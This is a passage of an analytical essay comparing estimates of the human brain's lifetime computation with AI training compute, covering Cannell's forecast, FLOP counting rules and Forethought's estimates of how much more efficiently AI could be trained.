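| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, a 2022 network that plays *Minecraft* | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human by age 30 | 10^25 |

Cannell ranked the systems by intelligence and found that the order broadly matched their total computation. He concluded that people are exceptional mainly because they have large brains and long childhoods, with language letting each generation learn from the last. He extended the trend in AI training compute to predict that systems roughly as capable as people would arrive between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032.

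The order of the animals is weak evidence for the rule. The number of neurons, the number of synapses and the time to maturity all increase from roundworm to human, so ranking the animals by any of these would give much the same order. The list also covers 14 orders of magnitude, which makes a rough match easy. Cannell needs other factors to explain some animals he left off the list. The long-finned pilot whale may have more synapses than a person, and he suggests it is less intelligent because it matures sooner and has fewer opportunities to use tools in the open ocean.

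Cannell's ranking of brains against AI models depends on how he counts operations. He multiplies each animal's synapses by 100 operations a second, although he puts the average firing rate at about 1 per second. For people, he justifies the difference by treating 10^14 signals a second through sparse connections as roughly equivalent to 10^16 FLOP/s on chips designed for dense calculations. Counting only the signals would lower every brain's total by a factor of 100, which would leave the animals in the same order but reduce the human total to 10^23, below GPT-3's.

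Algorithms also improve, so the same amount of computation achieves more each year. At the threefold annual rate given by Astral Codex Ten, a training run in 2026 could achieve as much as one about 730 times larger in 2020. Total computation alone can therefore be used to compare systems built with similar methods, but not to set a permanent threshold for human ability. Cannell accepts that new algorithms may be needed, but expects computing power to be the main constraint on finding them.

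His rule also depends heavily on the qualification that the system must be efficient. He includes the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which he estimates performed the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 FLOP between 2018 and 2022. That is 5,000 times his total for a human, but the computers learned nothing. Computation matters only if it goes into learning something useful, and the rule provides no independent way to measure how well a system uses its computation.

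AI training has since passed Cannell's figure for a human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about science and law but could not do most jobs as well as a person, so reaching the human total is not enough by itself. This does not refute Cannell, who allows about an order of magnitude of uncertainty around that total and expects the chance of success to keep rising as training compute exceeds it.

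### Whether the two totals are in the same unit

As a formula, the rule of thumb for a language model's training compute is:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations belong to the forward pass, in which the model processes a token and makes a prediction. The other four belong to the backward pass, in which the training program works out how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations because the program calculates both how to change each parameter and how much error to pass back to the previous layer.

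If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those. The formula omits some of the computation that relates words to one another, which becomes significant in very long texts. Developers sometimes save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. The formula also omits these extra operations, although they take time on the chips.

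Training now often has a second stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how reinforcement learning follows the initial training on text and teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. The model typically produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Leaving out this stage would make the total too low, but multiplying every token by six would make it too high, because attempts that the developer scores and then discards have a forward pass for each token but no backward pass.

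The precision of the numbers also matters, because an operation counts as one FLOP whether it uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers, even though the 32-bit operation takes more circuitry and energy. A commenter on backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that NVIDIA's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, compared with about twice as many on older chips. FLOP totals for the same hardware and running time can therefore differ by a factor of two to four. The commenter had overestimated the compute behind some of Anthropic's Claude models and, assuming Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers, revised the guess to about a quarter as many FLOP but half as much hardware.

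The brain total doesn't separate forward and backward passes. Carlsmith's range already includes learning, so tripling the lifetime figure to add a backward pass would count learning twice. The choice of numerical precision is a judgement, and Carlsmith thinks 8-bit numbers would probably be enough to model a synapse. The closest AI equivalent of the brain total is therefore the number of low-precision operations across all stages of training.

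We can also apply the formula for language models to the brain. Suppose that it has 10^14 synapses, each of which acts as one parameter, and that it receives one data point per second for a billion seconds:

6 × 10^14 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

This estimate is close to the usual 10^24, but it doesn't independently confirm that figure, because it uses one of the same synapse counts and an arbitrary rate of one data point per second. At ten data points per second, roughly the rate at which people can recognise images, the total would be 6 × 10^24.

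Both totals are in FLOP, but they cover different activities. The brain total includes the work a person does before the age of 32, while a model's training total leaves out the work of the finished model. Both leave out the process that produced the design, which was evolution for the newborn brain and researchers' experiments and failed runs for the model. They also leave out the computation done by the people who wrote the books that both brains and models learn from. Differences in counting rules and precision probably change the comparison by less than one order of magnitude in most cases, so they matter much less than the estimate of the brain's computation rate. Leaving out evolution could matter far more, because nobody knows how much training it would take to replace what a baby is born with.

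### The lifetime figure beside actual training runs

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the lifetime figure. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and backslashN says this total includes reinforcement learning. Comparing such runs with 10^24 FLOP tests whether a particular set of methods can produce transformative AI with one brain's worth of computation. PaLM passed 10^24 FLOP in 2022 without transforming the economy, which is evidence against a multiplier of 1 or less for the methods Google used. The comparison can't test whether the brain rate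 is right, or whether a better method could succeed with 10^24 FLOP. Some of the data are also unsuitable for testing how ability depends on computation, because Epoch AI has estimated training compute from benchmark scores where developers disclose too little, and those estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

### Estimating the room for more efficient training

Cotra started with the brain and estimated how much computation AI would need. More recently, researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, have instead started with an assumed AI training run and used the brain's lifetime computation to estimate how much more efficient training could become.

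Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider what might happen after AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They suppose that the first such system takes 10^28 FLOP to train and does as much as a human expert with each unit of computation once it is running:

10^28 ÷ 10^24 = 10,000

Human learning would then be about 10,000 times as efficient as the system's training. Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to six orders of magnitude for this gap, to allow for uncertainty about both the training run and the brain. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's rate of computation gives lifetime totals of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, which are six and two orders of magnitude below 10^28. Uncertainty about the brain would therefore produce the same interval by itself, so the interval makes little allowance for a training run much larger or smaller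 than Davidson and Houlden assume.

They also argue that a developer could do better than the human brain, and estimate the possible gains from several sources:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More training data for a brain-sized model | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
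| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total possible improvement to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

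The largest item depends on the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 DeepMind study of language models, which found that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best results for a given amount of computation. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a brain receives only one data point for every 100,000 synapses. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on much more data could use about 30,000 times less computation to match an adult. They acknowledge that the best ratio for a brain could be completely different.

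This is compatible with Cotra's point that people learn from much less data than AI models, because a learner can need little data and still use more computation than necessary. Larger language models tend to learn more from each example, but they need more computation to process it. An animal can't live for thousands of years to collect more data, so a very large network may suit it even if it would be a poor choice for a developer with plenty of text.

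Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) makes a similar calculation with a larger training run. It assumes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 will be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which implies about 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6. If GPT-6 got as much out of each operation as a person does, its training would be 100,000 times (5 orders of magnitude) less efficient than human learning. Adding the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude from Davidson and Houlden to these 5 gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note.

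MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same comparison to say that language models seem to learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans". That number comes from dividing the compute of a projected training run by the lifetime figure, though the wording suggests a measurement of existing models. Using Grok 4's training compute instead gives a ratio of 500. Neither ratio measures learning efficiency unless the model and the person end up with comparable abilities.

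The size of the gap also does not show how much of it developers can close. If people learn efficiently because of what evolution built into them, matching a child would require finding a substitute for that inheritance as well as a better learning rule. Davidson and Houlden note that the gains they consider would be much larger than any on record. The fastest gain they cite made training models at the level of GPT-2 about 100 times more efficient in three years.
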